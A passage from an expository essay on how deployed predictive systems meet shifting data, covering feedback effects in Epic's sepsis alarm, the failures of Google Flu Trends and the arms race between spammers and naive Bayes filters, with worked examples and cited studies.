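| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide. The first version, run in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. It seems to have largely lost the dependence on doctors' actions that undermined the first version.

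The model still performs differently across hospitals. An alarm set at a score of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch far fewer in Michigan, where it would have to be set at 14 to catch 60%. The model did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival. It was unreliable during the first hour for patients without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Since every site had tuned the model, the results don't show how it performs without tuning.

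The AUCs in the table also overstate how well the alarm works in everyday use, because they are based on a single score for each patient's whole stay, while nurses have to respond to individual alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the common reliance on per-patient evaluations. When Wong and colleagues counted every score in their 2026 study and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision was only 2% to 4%. Depending on the hospital, staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 high scores to find one such case. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms, but most of those that remained were still false.

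By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### How a useful alarm changes its own test data

All these studies compare alarms with patients' later outcomes, which the alarms may have influenced. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, so its precision should be 40%. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 cases, only the other 20 appear in the records, and the measured precision is 20%. If treatment prevented all 40, the measured precision would be 0%.

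In general, if p is the share of flagged patients who would have fallen ill and e is the share of those cases that treatment prevents,

measured precision = p × (1 − e).

The records contain only the product p(1 − e), where p is the share of alarms that would be correct without treatment and e is the share of those cases that treatment prevents. A measured precision of 20% could come from a good alarm with an effective treatment (p = 40%, e = 50%) or from a worse alarm with a useless treatment (p = 20%, e = 0). Effective treatment also lowers measured sensitivity. In the first example, 100 alarms identify 40 future cases, and treatment prevents 20 of them. If another 20 patients fall ill without an alarm, the alarm identified 40 of 60 future cases, or 67%, but the records show 20 of 40, or 50%.

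An alarm can also inflate its own measured performance. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alarm that prompts those orders may cause a doubtful case to be recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results. They found it reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, and that the hospitals were already using alarms from the old one. But the rate would also stay the same if the alarm prevented some cases and added about as many doubtful ones to the records.

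The 2021 Michigan study avoided most of this distortion by excluding stays in which staff could have received an alarm. Kamran and colleagues included those stays and got an AUC of 0.62, almost the same as the 2021 study's 0.63. So the distortion was probably small in Michigan, as it would be if the alarm had little effect on treatment.

Juan Carlos Perdomo and others gave this problem a general form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. An ordinary test assumes that the deployment distribution Q would be the same whichever model the developers chose. In performative prediction Q depends on the model f, so

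error in use = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from Q(f).

Two models can no longer be compared fairly on one set of records, because each would have produced different records if deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this change in the data as a distribution shift caused by deployment. In sepsis prediction, the change would be concept shift, because patients with the same vital signs fall ill less often once the alarm leads to treatment.

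Retraining on the new records is the obvious remedy, but it can do harm. As a made-up example, suppose doctors treat a group of patients more aggressively the higher the risk that a model announces, with the result that

share who fall ill = 40% − ½ × announced risk.

The first model, trained on untreated patients, predicts a 40% risk of illness. Doctors act on the prediction, and 20% fall ill. The developers retrain the model on those records, and it predicts 20%. The doctors become less cautious, and 30% fall ill. Further rounds give 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%, where the predicted risk equals the share of patients who fall ill. The final model is accurate, but more patients fall ill than the 20% under the first model, whose prediction was 20 points too high.

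According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern held, long before machine learning, that an influential economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself by changing what people do. Later scholars answered that an accurate forecast can exist as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, as it does in the example. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however they influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events, and hospitals install sepsis alarms mainly to steer events.

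The best way to judge whether an alarm helps patients is therefore to compare similar patients treated with and without it. *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, an AJMC article by people who introduced the Epic alarm in an emergency department, describes such a comparison. Over five months, they randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard care or to standard care with the alarm. They then concluded that it would be unethical to withhold the alarm from anyone. By contrast, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model. The two findings need not conflict, because the benefit of an alarm also depends on who receives it and what they do next.

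## Google Flu Trends and change without an adversary

Google Flu Trends was a free website that estimated how much flu there was from what people typed into Google's search engine. Google launched it in November 2008 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. Its data came from a commercial search engine that Google kept redesigning and whose users changed their habits for their own reasons. Nobody set out to mislead the system, and its main errors did not come from people acting on its estimates, as can happen with a sepsis alarm.

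Google tried to match official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, doctors and clinics across the country report what share of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC takes a week or two to publish the results, and Google hoped to estimate the same figures within about a day.

### Fifty million queries and four winters

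The developers started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. For each one, they calculated what share of all searches it made up in each region every week. They then compared each query on its own with the CDC's figures for nine regions, using 128 weeks from four flu seasons between 2003 and 2007. They ranked the queries by how closely they followed the official figures, and kept the top 45 because that number gave the best fit on held-out data. Finally, they added the 45 shares together and fitted a single equation for all regions:

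log-odds that a doctor's visit is for flu-like illness = α × log-odds that a search is one of the 45 + error,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

The developers tested the finished model on 42 weeks of data up to May 2008. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 means that two series rise and fall together perfectly. This was a better test than a random split because all the test weeks came after the training weeks.

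The method was weak because the developers had screened 50 million queries against a short record. The record covered nine regions over 128 weeks, which gave 1,152 data points, but these were far from independent because all the regions went through the same four winters. If, hypothetically, an unrelated query had a one-in-a-million chance of following the official figures closely enough, about 50 of the 50 million would do so by luck. The developers reduced this risk by favouring queries that also matched the differences between regions.

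Queries that matched the flu data by chance would also tend to fail on the later weeks, but seasonal queries would not. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science*, calls the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Searches for "high school basketball" ranked in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, and they would have matched the next winter too. The developers left that query out, but other winter searches are harder to spot.

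*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, supports this description with a breakdown of the first model's queries. Queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2% of the search volume, while searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% and searches about related diseases such as strep throat another 16%. Many of these searches probably came from people with flu or their families, but they would also rise in a winter with little flu.

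### The pandemic that began in spring

A new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in spring 2009, when the flu season is normally over. At the peak of this first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits nationwide were for flu-like illness, but Google's estimates never went above 1.5%. In New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania the figures were 4.9% and 1.4%. These figures come from *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), which compared ten years of Google's estimates with official data.

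Cook and colleagues found that people had searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. They suggest that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. Many people searched for "swine flu", but the model could not use that query because searches for it had no history of matching the official figures. The official figures may also have shifted, since people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

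The two studies report different results for how closely the estimates followed the wave. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 after leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage. Olson and colleagues included those weeks, started the wave about a month later, and found that the estimates explained 91% of the variation in the official figures, a correlation of about 0.95. Even a high correlation does not show that the estimates were accurate, because correlation, like AUC, does not measure whether they are the right size. Estimates of 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3% would correlate perfectly with official figures of 2%, 4% and 6%.

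Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009 with one fitted to data that included the first wave. The new model used about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of their volume, up from 8% in the first model. It closely followed the much larger autumn wave at the national level. But over the whole period of use that Olson and colleagues studied, both models did worse than on the data used to build them. The share of national variation they explained fell from 91% to 64% for the first model and from 94% to 73% for the second.

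### Two years of overestimates

From August 2011 to September 2013, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. For the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86% against the CDC's figure of 1.74%. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated 10.56% against the CDC's 4.52%. *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) used a chart to draw attention to the gap that January, and Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* made it widely known in February.

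*Google Disease Trends*, an account by Google's engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues, says that their main aim was to identify when a flu season started and peaked, and that the number of cases was usually secondary. The estimates did badly on timing too. Olson and colleagues found that the estimates put the start of the national season eight weeks too early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, and the peak of the second season three weeks too late. Estimates that are too high will cross any fixed threshold for the start of a season too soon.

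Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated the models every year. According to Copeland and colleagues, Google did not update the American model annually, because the 2009 version continued to perform well. Google revised it in 2013 and again in 2014, and stopped publishing estimates a year later. It told MobiHealthNews that the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data, which it continued to supply to research institutions.

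### A forecast from old official figures

A correlation of 0.97 sounds impressive, but flu levels usually change gradually, so an old CDC figure is already a good guess at the current one. The simplest forecast takes the official figure from two weeks ago and adjusts it with a straight line:

flu this week = a + b × flu two weeks ago.

*The Parable of Google Flu* used a slightly fuller version, which drew on three past weeks of data and adjusted for the time of year. That version's average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's estimates over the same period. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old were more accurate than Google's estimates. People knew of this problem before the large overestimates. The *Science* article cites a 2010 study that found Google's estimates not much better than a simple projection from CDC data. Messy Matters' *The Future is Yesterday*,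 a blog post about the comparison, shows a forecast from two weeks of past data beating one from searches in the South Atlantic region.

These comparisons used the CDC's final figures, which are more accurate than the ones available at the time. Clinics often report late, so the CDC revises each week's figure, sometimes months afterwards. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) repeated the comparison using an archive of the CDC's first releases. It estimated each week's flu level for the country and its ten health regions. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of these estimates, in percentage points.

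| Estimate | Four other seasons, 2010–2015 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from CDC data alone | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Google's estimate | 0.62 | 2.40 |
| Google's estimate, corrected with recent CDC data | 0.46 | 0.79 |

With real-time data, Google's estimates are only slightly worse than the simple forecast in four of five seasons, but the 2012–13 season remains a serious failure.

### Three explanations

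The first explanation is that the developers had fitted the model to ordinary winters. The evidence for this is good for 2009, when flu came at an unusual time of year and the model missed it. It is weaker for 2011 to 2013, when flu came in winter as usual and most of the queries were about flu symptoms. Copeland and colleagues calculated that the 2009 model, refitted to data up to 2012, would have estimated 8.21% for the worst week of January 2013, removing about two-fifths of the error. Giving each query its own weight, instead of adding all the queries together, would have lowered the estimate to 5.82%. But Google tried that method after seeing the season, so this result is weak evidence that it would have worked beforehand.

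Copeland and colleagues blamed news coverage for the error. The flu season of 2012–13 was early and severe, New York declared a public-health emergency, and worried people who were not ill may have searched for flu. The model was certainly sensitive to publicity. When the *New York Times* printed one of its queries in 2008, searches for that query rose at once. Google had a filter for sudden spikes, but it was designed for bursts of a few days, and the 2012–13 spike lasted all season.

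Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, call the evidence for this explanation "tenuous". The estimates were already about 65% too high at the start of 2012, before the news coverage. Google's chart comparing coverage with errors also seems to leave out coverage before 2010, including that of the 2005–06 bird flu scare and the 2009 pandemic, when the 2009 model did relatively well. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the developers had fitted that model to data from the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic, and so would have tended to reject queries that had surged with the news. The autumn of 2009 is a fairer test, and the model passed it. News coverage may well have made the overestimates of January 2013 worse, but it is a poor explanation for two years of them.

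A third possible cause is a change in the search engine itself. *The Parable of Google Flu* notes that Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms, and that in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who searched for "flu" might then search for flu treatments, and someone who searched for a cough might check whether it was a cold or flu. Both kinds of follow-up search closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. The long run of overestimates began about two months after the first change.

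A simplified equation shows why this would matter:

flu searches = r × people who are ill + w,

where r is the number of flu searches per ill person and w is the number of searches by people who are well. Google's model could work only if r and w stayed roughly as they had been in the past. News coverage mainly raises w, while suggested searches can raise r. If r doubles, the same amount of flu produces twice as many searches from ill people, and the model counts them as more illness. This is a concept shift, because the right answer for a given volume of searches has changed.

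The evidence about the search engine is circumstantial. News coverage and illness tend to peak together, so it is hard to tell from the errors whether r or w rose. Outsiders also did not know which queries the model used. They had to rely on a public Google tool that found searches matching a given series, and it returned none of the example queries Google had published. Copeland and colleagues said that publishing the list would attract searches and spoil the estimates, a reasonable concern given what happened in 2008. In *The new thing in Google Flu Trends is traditional data* (2014), the *New York Times* reported that Lazer was still asking to see at least some of the terms. Google could have checked its own logs to see how many flu searches began with a click on a suggestion, but Copeland and colleagues do not discuss the changes to search.

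Google had good commercial reasons to make these changes, and they may have made search more useful to people who were ill. Its engineers had no particular reason to keep the number of flu searches per patient constant. Google could also change search for everyone overnight, whereas a manufacturer does not normally alter thermometers already in use. *The Parable of Google Flu* counted 86 announced changes to search in June and July 2012 alone.

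### Combining searches with official data

Google had one big advantage over the developers of the radar networks, because the right answers arrived every week. Its errors also persisted, so an overestimate one week made another likely the next. *The Parable of Google Flu* used this to correct the estimates, with a model that combined Google's latest estimate, older CDC figures, the time of year and Google's errors from two and three weeks earlier. The average error fell to 0.232 percentage points, less than half that of Google's estimates and about a quarter less than that of the forecast from CDC data.

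Google did not correct its estimates in this way until 2014. It explained that its earlier models had used official data only for their initial training, whereas the new one would take in CDC figures throughout the season. Kandula and Shaman found that this final version was not a marked improvement. The 2013 revision had already reduced the overestimates, although Lazer and colleagues found that its estimate of the next season's peak was still about 30% too high. Over its first 30 weeks, the revised model had an average error of 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for the forecast from CDC data and 0.085 for a combined model. With so few weeks of data, none of these differences was statistically significant.

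Defenders of the approach point to such combinations. Google's developers presented the system as a supplement to official surveillance and warned that panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates. Kandula and Shaman argue that critics judged it against goals it was never meant to meet. Lyn Finelli, the CDC's head of flu surveillance, told Nature after the 2013 failure that she still looked at it all the time. Lazer and his co-authors also wrote, in a reply about Twitter data, that the problems were not inherent to the field.

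Later studies mostly support the defenders. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that kept updating the relation between searches and flu. Adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the model's error by 16% to 53%, depending on how many past weeks it learned from. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined recent flu levels with public search data and reported better national results than any existing system based on Google searches. *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* tested its models on the figures available at the time of each forecast. Adding Twitter data to past flu data reduced the error by 17% to 30%.

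With their corrections, Kandula and Shaman reduced the average squared error by 44% in the four other seasons and by 89% in 2012–13. They conclude that Google could have avoided its extreme failures, which seems right. But in their results, the corrected estimate for 2012–13 was still worse than a forecast that used no search data, with a typical error of 0.79 points compared with 0.66. A correction based on past errors takes time to adjust when the relation between searches and illness changes quickly.

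All these repairs depend on the official reporting system, which search data was supposed to outpace. Messy Matters suggests that search data may be most useful in countries where internet access has grown faster than public-health services. But Google could offer Flu Trends only where it had official figures to fit the model to. A country without them could not have built the model in the same way, and could not have used weekly figures to discover that an estimate of 10.56% should have been 4.52%.

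## Spam filters and senders who adapt

Spammers try to deceive filters because they make money only when their messages get through, whereas nobody set out to deceive Google Flu Trends. Spammers can find out which messages arrive and rewrite the ones that don't. A filter that blocks a lot of spam therefore gives them a reason to send mail unlike the mail its developers tested it on.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

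In the early 2000s the standard spam filter used a method called naive Bayes. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then treats each word in a new message as a separate piece of evidence:

score = ln( share of mail that is spam / share that is legitimate ) + the sum, over the words in the message, of ln( share of spam with the word / share of legitimate mail with the word ).

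The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, so a score of 0 means that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely. The method is naive because it assumes that words occur independently within each kind of mail. This assumption is false, since a message that mentions a mortgage is more likely to mention interest rates. The filter often works well despite this.

As a made-up example, suppose half of the training mail is spam, so the first term is 0, and a new message contains three telling words. (Some versions also count the words that are absent, which this example ignores.)

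| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 5% | ln 6 = 1.79 |
| offer | 20% | 4% | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | ln 20 = 3.00 |

The total is 6.40, which means odds of 600 to 1 that the message is spam.

The filter also needs a threshold. Losing a real message is usually much worse than seeing an unwanted one, so suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, delivering spam loses 1 and blocking a legitimate message loses 10. If p is the probability of spam, blocking the message earns p − 10(1 − p) points on average, and delivering it earns (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when p is above 11/13, or about 85%, which corresponds to odds of 5.5 to 1 and a score of 1.70. This message scores well above that, so the filter blocks it.

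### Adding innocent words

The spammer can leave the offer as it is and add three words, say "agenda", "attached" and "Thursday". If each appears in 2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, each adds ln(0.2), or −1.61, to the score. The score falls from 6.40 to 1.57, just below the threshold. The filter then delivers the message, and the recipient sees the same advert for pills with three odd words at the bottom.

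Real spammers were doing this by 2003. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes messages peppered with common English words that the recipient's mail program would hide or make inconspicuous. Other messages had stray punctuation or invisible HTML comments inside words, so that a person could read "click here" but a simple filter did not find the phrase.

The developers' counts were correct when they made them. If half of all spam later contains "agenda" while legitimate mail stays the same, the word's contribution should be ln(50/10), or +1.61. This change is another case of concept shift. The word is now evidence of spam, but a filter with the old counts still treats it as evidence that a message is legitimate.

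No sample of past mail could have contained this change, because the spammers chose "agenda" in response to this filter's counts and would have chosen different words if the counts had been different. This is another case of performative prediction, like the sepsis alarms. Old mail is still useful because it contains the tricks that spammers used against earlier filters. Fawcett mentions filters that remove stray punctuation before reading the words and then count the punctuation as further evidence of spam, but this helps only against tricks that somebody has already tried.

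### A game between spammer and filter

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to calculate the spammer's response in advance by treating filtering as a game in which each side has its own payoffs. The filter's payoffs are those in the example above, although the researchers also tried penalties of 100 and 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change made to it. In the simplest version, each added word loses the spammer 1 point, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss.

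The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and leaves the message unchanged if that set costs more than a delivered message would earn. When changes differ in cost, finding the cheapest set is a hard packing problem, which Dalvi and colleagues solved approximately by rounding the scores. When every word costs the same, the spammer can add words in order of how much they lower the score, starting with the one that lowers it most.

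The filter's answer is to recalculate how likely spam is to look like the message it has received. If x′ is the received message,

new probability of x′ given spam = the sum of the old probabilities, given spam, of every original x that the spammer would have turned into x′.

The probabilities for legitimate mail do not change, because its senders have no reason to disguise it. A message that contains several words typical of legitimate mail and only just passes the old threshold now looks suspicious, because spammers would have changed many different messages into it. Checking every possible original message would take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues added up the probabilities of only those that differ from the received message in one word, and found that this worked well.

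They tested the idea on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. They divided the collection into ten parts and tested filters on each part after training them on the other nine. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed.

| What the spammer could do | Plain filter | Adversary-aware filter |
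|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words of up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With up to 20 added words, every spam message got past the plain filter. Its overall accuracy was still 83%, because most of the collection is legitimate mail and the filter blocked only two legitimate messages. The adversary-aware filter did about as well against disguised spam as the plain filter did against ordinary spam. It did less well when the spam used synonyms, probably because replacing a few words leaves a message looking more like normal writing than adding a string of innocent words does.

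The experiment made the spammer's task fairly easy, because words that are common on a linguistics mailing list and almost unknown in spam are not hard to find. Fawcett also notes an objection that mailing-list messages may not represent most people's mail. But the plain filter also did badly on a second collection of conference announcements, job adverts and spam, where it lost more points for missed spam than it earned for correct decisions.

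### What the filter has to assume

The good results depend on strong assumptions. Each side must know the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer must know every word count in the filter. The training mail must be free of tampering. The spammer must also believe that the filter is an ordinary one and respond to it in the best possible way, because the filter relies on that response. Dalvi and colleagues accept that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think that each side could make a rough guess.

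The filter is designed on the assumption that a spammer will disguise an obvious spam message if this can be done for less than 20 points. If such a message arrives undisguised, the formula gives it a probability of zero among spam, and the filter delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues noticed a benefit of this, since the filter stopped blocking some legitimate messages that merely looked like spam. Taken literally, though, the same rule would also deliver the original message about pills if the spammer had not added the three words.

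They also let the game continue for many rounds on Ling-Spam, and the filter's payoff kept switching between two values. This can happen if, for example, the two most innocent words are "grammar" and "syntax" and the spammer needs only one of them.

1. The spammer adds "grammar" to every message. A new filter trained on this mail learns that "grammar" is common in spam.
2. The spammer switches to "syntax". The next filter learns to distrust "syntax", but "grammar" has disappeared from spam and looks innocent again.
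3. The spammer goes back to "grammar".

The cycle depends on each new filter learning only from the latest round. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, a master's thesis at the University of Oregon, Bhuthegowda (2018) compared filters trained on longer and shorter histories of mail. Bhuthegowda divided 30,540 messages into ten batches and simulated a spammer who altered each batch in response to the current filter. When the spammer removed incriminating words, the best filter was one trained on all the altered batches so far, and training only on the latest altered batch gave worse results. When the spammer added words instead, a filter trained on a long history did about equally well whether that mail was altered or not. Filters trained on longer histories also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much exposure to old tricks helped.

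### Learning about a filter by probing it

A real spammer usually can't read a filter's word counts. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticised the assumption that a spammer knows the filter perfectly, and asked how much a sender could learn just by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter accepted. In their setup, the sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts.

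If a filter adds up a weight for each word, as naive Bayes does, a sender can provably find a version of a blocked message that gets through, using at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The number of test messages the sender needs grows at most polynomially with the number of words in the filter, while trying every combination would take exponentially many.

They also tried this on filters that used more than 250,000 features and were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated sender worked from lists of ordinary English words. A short list did almost as well as a 23,000-word dictionary, and the researchers considered the number of test messages reasonable.

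Keeping the filter secret therefore slows spammers down but doesn't make evasion impossible. But the proof assumes that the filter stays the same during the probing and that the sender always learns the result. A mail provider can make both assumptions less true, for example by updating the filter often or by noticing an account that receives hundreds of slightly different adverts.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the filter

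Spam would change even if nobody filtered it. Fawcett cites one user's records for a month in which spam ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's mail. The first term in the naive Bayes formula would be −0.75 at 32% and +2.20 at 90%, a difference of 2.95, which is about as much as "pills" contributes in the example. The number of spam messages can also fall suddenly, as it did in November 2008 when McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline.

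The subjects of spam change too. In April 2003 spammers sent enormous numbers of adverts for packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", then stopped. The words that identified those adverts soon became almost useless for detecting spam. Fawcett also found words that appeared in bursts during 2002, including "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" during a wave of bank-account scams and "Christmas" late in the year.

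These changes call for a different response from changes that spammers make to get past filters. If playing cards come into fashion, adding recent mail to the training set solves the problem until the next fashion. But if spammers are avoiding whatever the filter detects, they will adapt to the retrained filter too. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

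Their paper includes a small comparison of the two. They trained filters on the linguistics mailing list and tested them on the collection of conference and job announcements, ignoring the difference in the share of spam. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. Moving to a new source of mail therefore did little harm, whereas adding up to 20 words defeated the plain filter completely. However, both collections contain academic mail, and the filters might have done worse on a teenager's inbox.

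### Did filters drive out old tricks?

Researchers can look for adaptation in real spam by checking whether a trick becomes less common after filters begin to detect it. Calton Pu and Steve Webb tried this in 2006 with several years of spam and SpamAssassin, a free filter that gives a message points for each suspicious feature it finds. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports that Pu and Webb followed 495 of these features. They classed 236 as extinct, meaning that the features had disappeared or nearly disappeared by the end, and 64 as coexisting with the filters at a steady level. The other 195 followed mixed or erratic patterns.

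Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study in 2008 with 169,274 spam messages and counted 316 extinct features, 197 coexisting and 111 mixed. These counts are hard to compare with the original ones because Pu and Webb had not published their exact rules for sorting the features. The replication could also count a feature as extinct if it had been absent almost throughout, which probably inflates that count. SpamAssassin itself also changed, and only 383 of the 795 tests in version 3.1 remained in version 3.2.

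In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. For each release, they counted how many of its new rules an average message matched. With every release except the newest, the number fell after the release date. For example, the share of spam with invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% to 1% once a rule detected them. But some tricks survived, and the share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin had a rule against them.

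Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when filters detect a trick and then use it less. This is plausible, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and some of these would have become rarer anyway, as the playing-card adverts did. The use of HTML to disguise words, one of the study's examples, started to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin added rules against it in 2004. Other filters may have detected it earlier.

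The release from January 2007 was the best of the six on spam from 2006, detecting more than 65% of it, but it detected less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers quickly abandoned the methods of 2006. The sudden change may also be partly collection bias. Wang, Irani and Pu used a longer version of the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013). They report that one of its trap addresses received a flood of spam in 2006, mostly duplicates, and that the archive's owner then disabled the address.

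Guerra and colleagues make a better case that spammers do not all adapt at the same speed. They divided the messages into four groups by which releases of the filter detected them. The largest group contained 41% of the messages. Even the 2002 release caught 57% of them, and the two newest caught at least 97%. The researchers suspect that these are mostly old-fashioned adverts that mention Viagra without disguising the word. Another group contained 36% of the messages. The first three releases caught at most 7% of them, while the two newest caught nearly all.

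Much spam changes slowly because many senders keep using old software and old tricks while others invent new ones. This helps to explain a 2004 study of 2,500 spam messages by Terry Sullivan, cited by Guerra and colleagues, which concluded that spam's volatility was a myth. His finding seems to contradict the idea of an arms race. With both kinds of sender active, a filter designed against one clever spammer could do worse against those who still use old tricks, which is the weakness in the formula of Dalvi and colleagues. Guerra and colleagues propose combining old and new filters.

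### How much accuracy a filter loses with age

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how the age of training messages affects a spam filter. They used 160,000 messages that one person had received over about eight months, with the last month as the test. They trained the same filter on one earlier month at a time and reported 1 − AUC, the share of spam-legitimate message pairs that the filter ranks wrongly.

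When trained on mail from the month just before the test, the filter ranked 0.02% of pairs wrongly. With training mail about six months old the figure was 0.2%, and with mail about seven months old it was 0.1%. The error was five to ten times as high with the older mail, though still small. The measurement includes the effects of both adaptation by spammers and ordinary drift, and cannot separate them.

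The researchers then combined old legitimate mail with new spam, expecting the newer spam to help. The filter did worse than when both were old, because any sign that a message was recent now predicted spam. These signs included dates, the version numbers of mail servers and phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year". In use, all mail is recent, so legitimate messages also looked like spam. Errors rose sharply when the two samples came from different calendar years. Once the researchers removed these signs, mixing samples of different ages could improve the filter.

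Bhuthegowda's thesis covers a much longer period, from 2000 to 2016. It trains a separate filter on each year's spam, combined with about 19,000 legitimate messages from employees of the energy company Enron. The accuracy of the filter trained on spam from 2000 fell rapidly on spam from after 2001, then stayed roughly level. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 were highly accurate on spam from every year, including earlier years.

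These results don't show that spam stopped changing in 2005. The archive has far fewer messages from 2000 than from later years, so the first filter may have failed partly because it had too few examples. The legitimate mail also came from the same Enron collection in every test and dates mostly from 2000 and 2001. A filter could do well for years by recognising Enron's business vocabulary and treating everything else as spam. The strongest signs of legitimate mail included "dave" and "daren", presumably the names of people at Enron. The strongest signs of spam included modern character encodings, which Bhuthegowda says may reflect the age of the Enron messages. With newer legitimate mail, the later filters might not have stayed accurate for nearly as long.

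### Legitimate mail that nobody retrieves

Developers could retrain a filter every day if they knew which of its decisions were wrong. Recipients see the spam it lets through and may report it, but someone has to look in the spam folder to discover a legitimate message it has hidden. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* points out that such a message is lost if the recipient fails to retrieve it.

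Suppose that 5,000 legitimate messages arrive and the filter hides 10 of them. The user finds two, and the system assumes that everything left in the folder is spam. In general,

recorded false-positive rate ≈ true false-positive rate × share of hidden legitimate messages that users retrieve.

The true rate here is 0.2% and the recorded rate is 0.04%. The other eight messages enter the next training set labelled as spam. If they all came from the same new client, training on them makes the filter more likely to hide that client's mail.

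A better filter can make this worse. Fawcett quotes Ken Schneider, the technical head of a filtering company, as saying that filtering out even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose, because users then have to check the spam folder. People who trust their filter have no reason to check. The recorded error rate therefore falls both when the filter makes fewer mistakes and when users stop looking for them, and the records alone are not enough to determine which has happened.

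Martins da Cruz and Cormack note that it is usually impossible to get the correct label for every message, and that feedback sometimes exists for only one class. Labels can also arrive late, and Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) describes a public evaluation that gave filters one message at a time in order of arrival and delayed the feedback in some tests. Missing labels are harder to deal with than late ones because unreported mistakes are not a random sample. People are more likely to search the spam folder for a message they were expecting than for one from a stranger.

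### Spam written by language models

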